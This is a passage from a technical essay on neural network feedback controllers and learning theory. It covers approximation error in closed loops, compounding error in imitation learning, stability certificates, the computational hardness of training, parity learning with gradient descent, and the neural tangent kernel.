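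Coron and colleagues give a simpler case in which memory alone is not enough. The plant is x' = u, and the controller observes only x², which does not reveal the sign of x. A continuous controller with memory cannot stabilise this plant if the controller's rules stay the same over time, but it can if they depend on time.

A controller can also output a probability distribution over actions and sample from it. For the tree, the distribution would put about half its probability on steering left, about half on steering right and almost none on going straight. The robot must then keep to its choice, because if it sampled again ten times a second, it would steer left about as often as right and still head roughly towards the tree. Sampling a whole path at once avoids this problem, and Elamvazhuthi describes it as the dominant approach in robotics research on generative models.

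His own notes use randomness at each moment to avoid Brockett's obstruction. The controller brings the probability distribution of the state close to a chosen one concentrated around the target, rather than bringing every path to the target. In his simulation, a unicycle starts two units from the target, facing at right angles to it. The controller leaves it there without noise, but adding noise makes its heading wander, which lets it move towards the target.

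Elamvazhuthi's formula for the long-run distribution implies that the weakest noise he tests keeps the unicycle within about 0.21 units of the target 90 per cent of the time. With noise 40 times as strong, the distance is about 1.36. Weaker noise keeps the unicycle closer to the target, but the unicycle takes longer to explore new headings, and its final heading is completely random in every case. Elamvazhuthi acknowledges that this is weaker than ordinary stabilisation. His theory strictly covers only bounded regions, whereas the simulation lets the unicycle move anywhere on the plane.

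### The claim with its conditions

Universal approximation can still help prove results about control. *Semiglobal Optimal Feedback Stabilization of Autonomous Systems via Deep Neural Network Approximation* (Kunisch and Walter, 2021) uses it to prove that optimal stabilising network controllers exist for the problems studied. "Semiglobal" means the result covers bounded sets of starting states, however large.

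For networks with continuous units, the argument becomes valid with these conditions. Suppose that, for a particular plant and goal:

- some control law achieves the goal from every starting state in a closed, bounded region
- the law is a continuous function of the network's inputs, which may include a clock or memory as well as measurements
- those inputs stay within a closed, bounded region while the controller runs, even if its outputs are slightly wrong
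- every law within some fixed tolerance of this one also achieves the goal.

Then some finite network achieves the goal for that plant, though a different plant or goal may need a different network.

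## What a small approximation error does in the closed loop

Whether a close approximation to a good control law also works depends on the plant and on which measure of the error is small. For the one-number plant (next x = 2x + u, with u between −1 and 1), a small uniform error does limited harm, but a law with a small mean squared error can still fail.

### A small error everywhere

Suppose a network's output stays within 0.05 of the reference rule (−2x, clipped to the range from −1 to 1) at every x between −1 and 1. We call its error at the current state e.

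When x is between −0.5 and 0.5, the reference input cancels the doubling exactly, so the next state is e. That state and every later one are within 0.05 of the target.

When x is between 0.5 and 0.95, the reference input is a full push, and the next state is 2x − 1 + e. If d is the gap between x and 1, the next gap is 2d − e, which is at least 2d − 0.05. The gap's excess over 0.05 therefore at least doubles each step until x is below 0.5. From 0.94, for example, the state comes within 0.05 of the target in at most seven steps. The same argument applies to negative x, so every start with |x| below 0.95 ends within 0.05 of the target.

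The network can still do worse than the reference rule in two ways. It may fail to recover from starts between 0.95 and 1, where the reference rule succeeds. With e = 0.05, x goes from 0.96 to 0.97, then 0.99, then 1.03. The state also may not settle at 0. If e is always 0.05, x settles at 0.05. If e is −0.05 at x = 0.05 and 0.05 at x = −0.05, x can alternate between those two values forever.

How far the state strays also depends on the law that the network approximates. Suppose the law is u = −1.1x, again clipped. The next state near the target is then 0.9x + e, and with e = 0.05 the state settles at 0.5. The same error leaves the state ten times as far from the target as before, because this law removes only a tenth of the distance at each step.

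Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, prove a general version for smooth plants in continuous time. They assume that the ideal law brings the state to the target exponentially fast. There is then a function W, similar to the V in Sontag's formula, that falls at a rate of at least k₃|x|² under the ideal law. If the network's input is off by at most δ, the velocity is off by at most Lδ, where L measures how strongly the input affects the plant. This can raise W at a rate of at most k₄|x|Lδ, where k₄ depends on how steep W is. The fall outweighs the rise whenever

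|x| > k₄Lδ/k₃

so the state ends in a neighbourhood of the target whose size is proportional to δ. The result requires δ to be small enough and the start to be close enough to the target.

Such a guarantee is useful only if the neighbourhood is small enough for the task. Tyukin and Prokhorov (2009), in *Feasibility of random basis function approximators for modeling and control*, criticise a line of adaptive-control designs on this point. These designs set the hidden units at random and adjust only the output weights, which makes stability much easier to prove. But random units may need large output weights, and in the proof they examine, larger weights lead to a larger neighbourhood, which may not shrink to zero even without disturbances. In their test on a curve with three bumps, a network with 100 random units fitted worse than a fully trained network with four units.

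### A large error in a narrow interval

Now suppose the network matches the reference rule except on an interval of width 0.001 around 0.9, where it outputs +1 instead of −1. (A continuous network can come arbitrarily close to this by switching steeply at the edges.) The squared error there is 2² = 4. The interval takes up 0.001 of a range of length 2, so the mean squared error is 4 × 0.001/2 = 0.002. A network that is off by 0.05 everywhere has a mean squared error of 0.0025, so the first network is better by this measure.

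At 0.9, the next state is 2 × 0.9 + 1 = 2.8, and no controller can recover the plant from there. A start at 0.95 also fails, because a full push takes it to 0.9. Starts near 0.975 fail because they go to about 0.95 first, and the pattern continues towards 1. The failing starts form a series of intervals, each half as wide as the one before, so their total width is 0.002, or 0.1 per cent of the range.

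The first network could fail from up to 5 per cent of uniformly drawn starts, far more than the flawed one. But its failures are confined to a known strip at the edge of the range, and an engineer can keep the plant away from that strip. An engineer cannot tell from a limit on the mean squared error where the failures are. Any such limit, however strict, also allows failures, because narrowing the interval reduces the mean squared error in proportion while the error inside stays at 2.

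Rare failures matter more when the plant runs for a long time. Suppose gusts occasionally move the state to a random point between −1 and 1. Each gust has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a loss, so the chance of surviving 5,000 gusts is about 0.7 per cent. But if the gusts never move the state by more than 0.1, a plant that starts near the target never reaches 0.9, so the flaw does no harm.

Barron's bound limits only the mean squared error, so by itself it does not rule out a network like this one.

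### Accurate networks that failed

In their 2021 paper and a longer 2022 study, *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang found that networks with good test accuracy can fail as controllers. They computed optimal paths from many random starts and recorded the state and the optimal input along each path. They then trained networks to predict the input from the state by minimising the mean squared error, and tested the networks' accuracy on new optimal paths.

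One of their plants comes from a modified version of Burgers' equation, which describes how a quantity such as fluid velocity changes along a line. The plant has 64 state variables and two inputs, and it is unstable without control. For each training set size, they ran ten trials, each with new training paths and initial weights. Each trained network then controlled the simulated plant from 100 starting states at the edge of the training region.

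Only the most accurate of the standard networks stabilised the plant. In the 2021 experiments, which used 8 to 128 training paths, stability improved with accuracy on average, but some very accurate networks still failed. In one of these failures, the state followed the optimal path closely for about 15 units of time and then diverged.

The other plant is a simulated fixed-wing drone with 13 state variables. The network sets the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder. The drone can start at any heading and any roll angle, with its altitude off by up to 150 metres. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues trained 40 standard networks, ten at each of four training-set sizes from 32 to 256 paths. They report that most of them failed to stabilise the drone, including well-trained ones. Under these networks, the drone's resting states were often far from the target, which means steady flight at the wrong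 altitude, course or attitude.

These networks were small, with five hidden layers of 32 units, so larger networks trained on more data might fail less often. Still, the experiments show that accuracy on optimal paths does not reliably predict stability, because the test states all come from paths that the optimal controller produced, and a network's small errors take the plant to other states.

### Getting the slope right at the target

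The standard networks had to be very accurate before they could correct even tiny deviations near the target. This is because stability near a resting state depends on the slope of the control law there, and a small uniform error in approximating the control law does not limit the error in its slope.

Suppose that near the target a network's output in the one-number example is

u = −2x + 0.05 sin(100x)

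This approximation stays within 0.05 of the reference rule and matches it exactly at x = 0. But the next state is 0.05 sin(100x), which is about 5x for small x, so nearby states move away from the target. From 0.001, the state goes to about 0.005, then to 0.024, and it keeps moving within 0.05 of the target.

Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues remove this problem by design. Near the target, a smooth plant behaves almost like a linear one, for which engineers have a standard formula for the best linear controller, u = −Kx. They add a network N to this controller and subtract the network's value and slope at the target:

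u = −Kx + N(x) − N(0) − N′(0)x

This version has one state variable, a target at 0 and no limits on the input. At x = 0, the combined controller has the same value and slope as −Kx, whatever the network's weights. It therefore stabilises the system at the target when the state starts close enough, even if the network is poorly trained. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues also prove that controllers of this form can still approximate any continuous control law that is zero at the target and smooth near it.

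The design guarantees convergence from states close to the target, but it does not guarantee any particular distance. In the sine example, applying the correction without retraining gives the correct slope at 0, but the state converges only if it starts within about 0.011 of the target. Training has to ensure convergence from the rest of the region.

In the 64-variable experiments, every controller with a built-in linear part stabilised the plant from all 100 starts, even with little training data. On the drone, these controllers clearly did better than the standard networks but still failed from some starts. They also recovered from some starts where the linear controller alone failed. In one run that the linear controller and a controller with a built-in linear part both completed, the linear controller's cost was 36 per cent above the optimum and the other's was about 1 per cent above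 it.

Kunisch and Walter use the same two properties, the right value at the target and a small error in the slope, to prove that stabilising networks exist. They assume that the plant and the optimal law are smooth, and that small disturbances to the optimally controlled plant have proportionately small effects. They start from a stronger approximation theorem, which gives a network whose values and slopes are both within ε of those of the optimal law on a bounded region. They then subtract a constant to make the network's output zero at the target.

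If the network has no error at the target and its slope is off by at most ε, its error at x is at most ε|x|. The error therefore shrinks to zero as the state approaches the target, instead of holding the state some distance away. In the one-number example with ε = 0.05, the distance to the target shrinks at least twentyfold at each step once |x| is below 0.5. Kunisch and Walter show that for small enough ε, the network brings the plant all the way to the target from every starting state in a bounded set, along paths that differ from the optimal ones by at most a constant times ε.

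### Imitating an expert

Training on optimal paths is a form of imitation learning, in which a network learns a task from recordings of an expert. Imitation learning typically fails through compounding error, in which small mistakes lead to unfamiliar states, where the network makes larger mistakes.

The simplest analysis assumes a finite set of actions, so that the network either picks the expert's action or makes a mistake. Suppose that in the states the expert visits, the network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and that each step of a task costs between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the network never recovers from its first mistake and pays 1 for every remaining step. Over H steps, the expected extra cost is at most

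ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001, this is about 5 for a task of 100 steps, and doubling the task length roughly quadruples it. This is the quadratic bound associated with Ross and Bagnell (2010).

The DAgger algorithm collects data in the loop. The network controls the plant, the expert labels the states it reaches with the correct actions, and the network trains again on the enlarged data set. After several rounds, the error rate ε is measured on the states that the network itself visits. Each mistake then adds only as much cost as it would if the expert took over afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of at most 5, the expected extra cost over 100 steps is at most 100 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.5. This bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, H.

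The method requires an expert who can say what to do in unusual states, and it also requires letting an imperfect network run the plant. When a single mistake is irreversible, as with the two doors, even an expert who takes over afterward incurs a large loss.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that under some conditions the length of the task need not matter, even without further help from the expert. Their result covers networks that output a probability for each action and train on the log loss, which is large when the network gave the expert's action a low probability. A small log loss can make the network's whole runs resemble the expert's. If the two differ with probability at most p, the expected total cost differs by at most p times the largest possible total, however many steps the run has. This is compatible with the quadratic bound because longer recordings contain more examples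 of the same rule, so the error per step can fall as H grows.

### When actions are continuous

These results depend on the network sometimes choosing exactly the same action as the expert. That is reasonable when the actions are chess moves or words, but a network that outputs a force will almost never match the expert's force exactly.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, make this precise with the simple task of learning a function on the interval from 0 to 1, with slope at most 1, from n exact samples. A learner can reduce its average error to about 1/n, but in the worst case its probability of being exactly right at a new point is zero. The earlier analysis then counts a mistake at every step, so its bounds are too weak to be useful.

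Their main theorem shows that small errors in continuous actions can compound exponentially. It constructs a family of problems in which the plant is smooth and stable without any input, and the expert is smooth and keeps it stable. A learner can imitate the expert with a small average error εₙ on the expert's own states. But for every learning method that returns what the paper calls a simple controller, some problem in the family makes the extra cost at least proportional to

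1.05ᴴ εₙ

up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. A simple controller has no memory, its average output varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness in its output is the same in every state.

The proof uses two plants that the recordings do not distinguish. Each expert stabilises its own plant but destabilises the other, as can happen even with one variable. Suppose one plant follows next x = 0.5x + u and the other follows next x = 0.5x − u. The first expert applies −1.2x and the second applies 1.2x, so in both cases the next state is −0.7x, which shrinks. With the experts swapped, the next state is 1.7x, which grows. With one variable, you could tell which expert made any recording where x is not 0, so the proof uses more variables to hide the difference.

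Applying no input would keep both plants stable but would imitate both experts poorly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no simple controller can both imitate the expert closely and be guaranteed to stabilise the plant.

The obstacle is that the learner does not know the plant. A learner that did could consider only controllers that stabilise it. If the network's own closed loop is stable in a strong sense, with the effect of a disturbance shrinking by a factor ρ at each step, the extra cost is at most

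C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times the imitation error, where L limits the controller's slope and C is a constant of the loop. With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, this factor is 30, however long the task.

More complex controllers can also escape the lower bound. Simchowitz and colleagues tested several networks on a plant from their construction, on which the expert keeps one coordinate at exactly zero. A network trained on mean squared error drifted further and further away. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better. It improved again with action chunking, which means it produced four or eight actions at a time and carried them out without checking the state. During a chunk, the network does not react to its own errors, which this plant damps by itself. However, applying no input eventually beat every trained network, so the experiment shows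 that these policies can avoid one kind of failure but provides little evidence about their performance on ordinary tasks.

If a learner has only recordings of an expert and the plant may be unstable, no controller design can prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case. In the one-number plant, for example, an expert who holds x at exactly 0 produces recordings that contain only the state 0 and the input 0. A network that always outputs 0 fits these recordings perfectly, but under its control a deviation of one millionth doubles at every step and exceeds 1 after 20 steps.

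Recording the expert from many different starting states would fix the problem in this example, because the recordings would show that the input should be −2x. Simchowitz and colleagues prove more generally that if the expert stabilises the plant and the recordings are spread widely enough over the states, plain imitation works with limited compounding of errors.

The results fit together because they assume different things about the actions, the plant and the data.

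| Result | What it assumes | Extra cost as the task gets longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Exact matches are possible; recordings only; a fixed error rate per step | Grows at most quadratically |
| DAgger | The expert labels the states that the network reaches and can recover cheaply from mistakes | Grows linearly |
| Foster, Block and Misra | Exact matches are possible; training on log loss | Need not grow, as a share of the largest possible total |
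| Simchowitz and colleagues, stable plants | Continuous actions; unknown plant; recordings only; a simple controller | Grows exponentially in the worst case, up to a ceiling |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, unstable plants | Continuous actions; unknown plant; recordings only; any controller | Grows exponentially in the worst case |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, spread data | Continuous actions; a stabilising expert; widely spread recordings | Limited compounding |

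### Proving that a particular network works

After training, an engineer can try to prove that the network stabilises the plant. The usual proof, called a stability certificate, is a function like W that falls at every step under this network, together with a check that it does so throughout a region. Simulations can estimate how often a network fails, but a certificate has to cover every state in the region.

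For the one-number plant, |x| can serve as the function. Take the network with two ramp units that reproduces the reference rule, and suppose an engineer knows only that its slope never exceeds 2 and can evaluate it at chosen points. The drop in |x| over one step is

|x| − |2x + u|

and this changes at a rate of at most 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 as x varies. Divide the states whose distance from 0 is between 0.05 and 0.95 into 100 cells of width 0.018. At the middle of each cell the drop is at least 0.059, and elsewhere in the cell it can be smaller by at most 5 × 0.009 = 0.045. So |x| falls by at least 0.014 at every step until it is below 0.05. Four more evaluations closer to the target show that it then stays there. In total, 104 evaluations prove that every start within 0.95 of the target ends within 0.05 of it.

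The same method would expose the network with the flaw at 0.9. That network's output rises from −1 to 1 within an interval of width 0.001, so its slope must reach at least 2,000. A slope that steep would require cells so narrow that the check would need about 36,000 of them, and some evaluations would land inside the flaw.

As in the staircase construction, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 cells per variable, six variables give 10¹² cells. Verification programs reduce this number by bounding the network's output over a whole box of states at once and splitting a box only when its bound is too loose, but in the worst case the number of boxes still grows exponentially.

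Checking stability close to a resting state takes much less computation. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues did this for their 64-variable plant by approximating the closed loop with a 64-by-64 matrix and computing its eigenvalues, which determine whether small deviations shrink. This check does not establish how large a deviation can be and still shrink.

A certificate also applies only to the plant model used to calculate it. If the real plant multiplies x by 2.1 instead of 2, the recoverable set ends at 1/1.1, or about 0.91. No controller could recover from starting points between 0.91 and 0.95, although the certificate for the original model covers them.

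## Does training find the network that the theorem promises?

The approximation theorem guarantees that a good network exists, and a stability certificate can prove that a particular network works. Neither produces the network, which nearly always comes from training.

For the one-number plant (next x = 2x + u), two ramp units and a constant can match the reference rule exactly. Suppose gradient descent starts with both units equal to the ramp r(x − 2). For every x between −1 and 1, x − 2 is negative, so both units output 0, and small changes to their weights don't change the output. Gradient descent therefore adjusts only the constant, which settles at 0, the average input under the reference rule. The trained network applies u = 0 everywhere, so x doubles at every step.

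Practitioners call such units dead and avoid the problem by starting with many random units. If each unit has a one-in-four chance of starting dead, two units will both be dead in one of every 16 starts, but 20 units will all be dead in about one of every trillion. Adding units makes this failure rare, but other failures are harder to prevent.

### From existence to gradient descent

In *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024), an entry in his online notebooks, the statistician Cosma Shalizi separates eight claims that people tend to run together:

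1. Some function in the family equals the target.
2. Functions in the family come as close as one likes to the target.
3. The target is in the family, and it alone has the lowest expected loss.
4. No function in the family has the lowest expected loss, but functions whose loss approaches the lower limit also approach the target.
5. As data accumulate, the functions that fit the data best approach the target.
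6. Some algorithm computes estimates that approach the target.
7. Some tractable algorithm does so.
8. Gradient descent, or one of its usual variants, does so.

Universal approximation (claim 2) concerns only which functions networks can approximate, not data or computation. Barron's bounds on learning from examples belong with claim 5, because they assume that someone has already found the best-fitting weights. Shalizi jokes that theoretical statisticians who write "argmin", the symbol for whatever minimises a quantity, leave the work of finding it to someone else.

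Anyone who trains a network relies on something like claim 8, but usually also needs the procedure to work with the number of examples they can collect. Claims 5 to 8 don't guarantee this, even together, because they only describe what happens as the data grow without limit.

### Depth as time, weights as input

Control theory offers another way to see the difference between existence and training. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to the numbers it receives:

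next z = z + sσ(Wz + b)

Here z is a list of numbers, σ acts on each of them separately, and s, W and b are the layer's weights. This has the same form as a plant that moves in steps, with the layer number as the time, z as the state and the weights as the input. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the corrections are small, the network approximates a differential equation, and training becomes the design of an open-loop input.

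The difficulty is that one input has to work for every data point, because the points start in different states but all pass through the same layers. For example, suppose points A at (0, 0) and C at (2, 0) belong to one class, and B at (1, 0) belongs to the other. No straight line separates B from A and C. The coordinates are x and h, and the weights produce two motions in turn.

| Stage | A | B | C |
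|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| After h' = r(x − 0.5) for 2 units of time | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| After h' = −r(x − 1.5) for 6 units of time | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

Now only B is higher than ½, so a final threshold unit can classify all three points. With time steps of 0.1, the two motions take 80 layers.

The example works because a ramp unit can move half the space while leaving the other half fixed. In *Neural ODE Control for Classification, Approximation and Transport*, Ruiz-Balet and Zuazua (2021) use this property to steer any finite number of distinct points to their classes with one common input. They construct the weights explicitly rather than finding them by minimising an error.

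*Universal Approximation Power of Deep Residual Neural Networks via Nonlinear Control Theory* (Tabuada and Gharesifard, 2020) proves a similar result for smooth units whose slope is a quadratic function of their value. These include the S-shaped unit, whose slope is σ − σ². With at least two numbers per layer, for any finite set of distinct points, some choice of weights brings each point as close as one likes to its target. The proof combines simple motions to produce motion in new directions, much as driving around a square changes x₃ in Brockett's plant. Brockett's obstruction does not apply because the weights vary with depth and do not have to be a continuous function of the state.

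Steering a finite set of points is only memorisation, since the points between them could end up anywhere. Tabuada and Gharesifard constrain those points by using monotone motions, which preserve order in every coordinate. A point that lies between two samples then ends up between their destinations, so a fine enough grid of samples controls the error over the whole region. They embed an arbitrary continuous target in a monotone one by adding coordinates. They first reported that n + 1 units per layer were enough for n inputs and n outputs, then corrected the number to 2n + 1 in *Universal Approximation Power of Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2024).

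The extra coordinates are needed because paths of a differential equation can't cross. On a line, for example, no control input can make two points swap places. Duan and Cai (2023), in *A Minimal Control Family of Dynamical Systems for Universal Approximation*, give the example of the function that sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁² + x₂², 0). Smooth reversible motions of the plane can approximate this function with arbitrarily small average error, but none comes uniformly close to it. They also show that in two or more dimensions, adding one nonlinear motion, produced by ramp units, to linear motions and shifts is enough to approximate every continuous target in this average sense.

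From this point of view, universal approximation is a reachability claim that some input takes all the data points close to their targets at once. It doesn't provide a method for finding that input from data. The usual training method is backpropagation, which Rodríguez Abella and colleagues derive as an optimal control problem. A forward pass computes the state at each layer, then a backward pass computes how much the final loss would change with each of those states, which gives the gradient for every weight. Gradient descent then updates the weights and repeats both passes.

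The gradients are all zero at the best weights, but they can also all be zero at worse ones. For example, a network might multiply its input by w₁ and then by w₂, with a target output of 1 for an input of 1. At w₁ = w₂ = 0 the squared error is 1, and changing either weight alone leaves the output at 0. Both gradients are therefore zero, although w₁ = w₂ = 1 would remove the error.

### Three units can be hard to fit

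Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, show that even for a tiny network, it is unlikely that any algorithm, gradient descent or a better one, can always find the right weights in polynomial time. Their network has n binary inputs, two hidden threshold units and one output threshold unit. Deciding whether any weights reproduce the labels of a given list of examples is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem would also yield one for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of them.

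The proof translates a puzzle into training data. The puzzle is to divide some objects into two groups so that no subset on a given list lies entirely within one group. If there are three objects and the listed subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the negative examples are 100, 010 and 001 (the single objects), and the positive examples are 000, 110 and 011 (the empty set and the listed subsets).

Putting objects 1 and 3 in one group and object 2 in the other solves the puzzle, and this grouping also gives weights for the network. One hidden unit switches on when −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ is above −½, which fails only at 100 and 001. The other switches on when 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ is above −½, which fails only at 010. The output unit switches on when both hidden units are on, and this produces the correct label for every example.

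A network that fits the examples also gives a solution to the puzzle. If one hidden unit were on at 000 but off at both 100 and 010, it would also be off at 110, which contradicts the positive label there. So the examples for which a given hidden unit is off form a valid group. Six further examples, with three extra inputs, prevent the output unit from combining the hidden units in any other way. A fast training algorithm would therefore solve the puzzle quickly for any number of objects.

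This result concerns the worst case of fitting examples exactly with one network. Judd had earlier shown that even getting two-thirds of the labels right is NP-complete for a class of larger, less regular networks. But Blum and Rivest point out that a different network or input encoding may make the same examples easy to fit. A larger model can be much easier to train than the smallest one that fits. For example, training a version of their network whose output unit switches on when exactly one hidden unit is on remains NP-complete if the inputs can take three values. A single threshold unit can fit the same examples if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. With 100 inputs, the unit has about 5,000 weights.

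### Networks that no algorithm can compute

Exhaustive search can solve Blum and Rivest's problem, but in other cases a good network exists that no algorithm can compute from the information available.

A small example shows how this can happen. For a fixed number a near 1, a network receives y and must return two numbers, z₁ and z₂, with az₁ + z₂ = y and |z₁| + |z₂| as small as possible. If a is below 1, the answer is (0, y), and if a is above 1, it is (y/a, 0). When a is exactly 1, both are correct. A trivial network can therefore compute a correct answer for every a.

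Suppose that the training procedure can measure a to any chosen accuracy, but never exactly. If a is 1, the procedure must stop after finitely many measurements and return some network. A value of a just below 1 and a value just above 1 could both have produced the same measurements, so the procedure would return the same network for them. At y = 1, the correct answers in those two cases are (0, 1) and roughly (1, 0), so the network's output must be wrong by at least ½ in one of the cases.

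*The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) proves limits on training for standard problems in scientific computing where the data are available only approximately. For any number of digits K above 2, there are problems for which accurate networks exist, but no training algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute a network correct to K digits with probability above ½. For the same problems, an algorithm can achieve K − 2 digits with a limited number of training examples, but K − 1 digits only if it may use arbitrarily many. The paper also gives conditions under which an algorithm does compute accurate and stable networks. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) notes that networks for reconstructing medical scans and similar images are also computable under some conditions and not under others.

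Training can fail to find a network that is both accurate and stable, even when one exists. According to *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021), many simple classification problems have such a network, where stable means that tiny changes to an input don't change its class. Yet any procedure that trains ramp networks of a fixed architecture on these problems produces one that is either inaccurate or unstable. This result doesn't rule out success for procedures that choose the architecture to suit the problem.

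### A hidden parity on 30 bits

Gradient descent can also fail on problems that other algorithms solve in a fraction of a second. The standard example is parity. Each input has 30 bits, and its label is +1 if an even number of the bits in a secretly chosen subset are 1, and −1 otherwise. The network has to learn the labels from random inputs.

A small network can represent the answer. Let s be the number of chosen bits that are 1. Then

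1 − 2r(s) + 4r(s − 1) − 4r(s − 2) + 4r(s − 3) − …

equals 1 at s = 0, −1 at s = 1, 1 at s = 2, and so on. With 30 bits, it takes at most 30 ramp units.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks to learn parities. The networks had ten times as many hidden units as input bits, which is more than enough to represent every parity. Learning became harder as they added bits, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

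The explanation lies in how little the gradient depends on the secret subset. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the correct label, and g(x) the rate at which the output changes with one particular weight. For half the squared error, the expected gradient for that weight is

average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x)

Only the second average, the correlation between g and the secret parity, involves the labels. There are 2³⁰ possible parities, about 1.07 billion, and any two are uncorrelated over random inputs. For any g, the squares of its correlations with them all therefore add up to the average of g², so g's squared correlation with a typical parity is about a billionth of that average.

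With two bits, the sum is easy to check by hand. Let g be 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the average of g² is ¼. The four parities have correlations of ¼, −¼, −¼ and ¼ with g, and the squares of these correlations also add up to ¼.

Adding up all the weights gives the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. The gradient's variance across the possible parities is at most G²/2³⁰, where G² is the average squared length of the list of rates g. The part of the gradient that reveals the subset is therefore typically no larger than G/32,768. The gradient from a batch of n random examples has sampling noise of roughly G/√n, so reducing the noise to that size takes a batch of about a billion examples. The theorem holds for any differentiable network, and making the network deeper or wider doesn't remove the factor of 2³⁰. The main problem is that the gradient is nearly the same for every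 subset, so it gives almost no indication of which one is correct. Local minima matter less here.

The examples themselves contain plenty of information. Each one is a linear equation, in arithmetic modulo 2, about which bits are in the subset. Ordinary elimination solves for all 30 unknowns after about 32 random examples on average. (If some labels are wrong, elimination breaks down, and nobody knows an efficient replacement.)

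The difficulty also depends on not knowing which bits matter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits, because the designer can build in the fact that every bit matters. If it is known that exactly three of the 30 bits matter, only 4,060 parities remain, so the bound on the typical signal rises to about G/64.

### Training from a specially built start

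Abbe and Sandon argue in *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) that this theorem doesn't rule out learning parity with every form of gradient training. The theorem concerns the expected gradient, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradients of individual examples, and the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from those. They conjectured that SGD could learn parity from carefully chosen starting weights that don't depend on the secret subset.

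*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves a far more general result. If any algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time, then SGD can also learn that class by training a polynomial-size network from suitable starting weights for a polynomial number of steps. This is much closer to a universal learning theorem than universal approximation is, because it covers the whole process of learning from data.

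The idea is to design a network that runs the other algorithm. Some weights serve as memory, and the network is built so that each gradient update writes the required numbers into them. For parity, the starting network would in effect contain a program for elimination, and SGD would supply the examples one at a time.

We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about ordinary training, which starts from random weights. A designer who can build the starting network already has an efficient learning algorithm and could run it directly. The order of the updates also matters. Abbe and Sandon prove that no starting weights make random parities learnable in polynomial time when gradients are averaged over large enough batches and a small amount of noise is added.

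### Learning the intermediate steps

Adding labels to the training data can help without any such design. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a task from small images, each containing a line that slopes up or down. The network receives k images at once and must output whether the number of lines that slope down is odd or even. When they trained only on the final answer, progress slowed sharply as k grew and eventually stopped. When they also trained part of the network on the slope in each image, it learned much faster. They ran 2,500 training steps with the extra labels and 20,000 without them.

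The same approach works for a hidden parity. Suppose the secret subset has 15 bits, and each training example lists the parity of the first two chosen bits, then that result combined with the third, and so on for 14 steps. Each step combines only two numbers. At the last step, the 30 bits and 13 earlier results form 903 possible pairs. By the same theorem, the typical signal at that step is at most about G/30, and a few thousand examples can reveal a signal of that size.

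*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2025) proves this for a one-layer transformer, which can learn a parity in a single gradient step when training supplies the correct intermediate results. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen et al., 2025) shows that intermediate steps can reduce the number of examples a transformer needs to learn a function from exponential to polynomial, even when the transformer can already represent the function without them.

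But the intermediate results reveal most of the secret subset, and only someone who already knows the subset can write them down. Assuming that someone can supply the intermediate results is reasonable for long division, where teachers know the steps, but not for a control problem that nobody has solved. Kim and Suzuki also study a transformer that has to generate the intermediate results itself during training. It can still learn efficiently, but only with additional data used to check whether its steps are sound.

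### Very wide networks

Other positive results cover ordinary training from random weights. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of N units and divides the sum of their contributions by √N. Changing the output by 1 then requires moving each unit's weights by only about 1/√N, or about a thousandth if there are a million units. The rates g at which the output changes with each weight therefore stay almost constant throughout training, and the network behaves as if it were linear in its weights. The error has the same bowl shape as in linear regression, so gradient descent can't get stuck.

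More precisely, let e be the list of the network's errors on the training examples. With very small steps, the errors change at the rate

e' = −Ke

where the entry of K for examples i and j is the sum, over all the weights, of g at example i times g at example j. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced this matrix in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel. If the inputs are distinct, K normally has only positive eigenvalues, and every error shrinks exponentially to zero.

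For two examples with similar inputs, K might have 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, which gives eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1. The average of the two errors then shrinks as exp(−1.9t), and their difference as exp(−0.1t). At t = 2, about 2 per cent of the average remains, compared with 82 per cent of the difference. The network therefore fits the average of the two targets much sooner than the difference between them.

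These theorems answer the worry about local minima, but the early proofs need very wide networks. Du and colleagues (2019) required a number of units proportional to the sixth power of the number of examples, which for 1,000 examples is 10¹⁸ before any constants. Later proofs need far fewer. Barron's advantage over polynomials and other fixed functions came from moving the units to suit the target. In these proofs the units hardly move, so the network may lose much of that advantage. Chizat and Bach (2018) analyse networks whose units do move. They prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, given suitable starting weights, reaches the lowest possible error if training converges. They don't show how long this takes or how many units are enough in practice.

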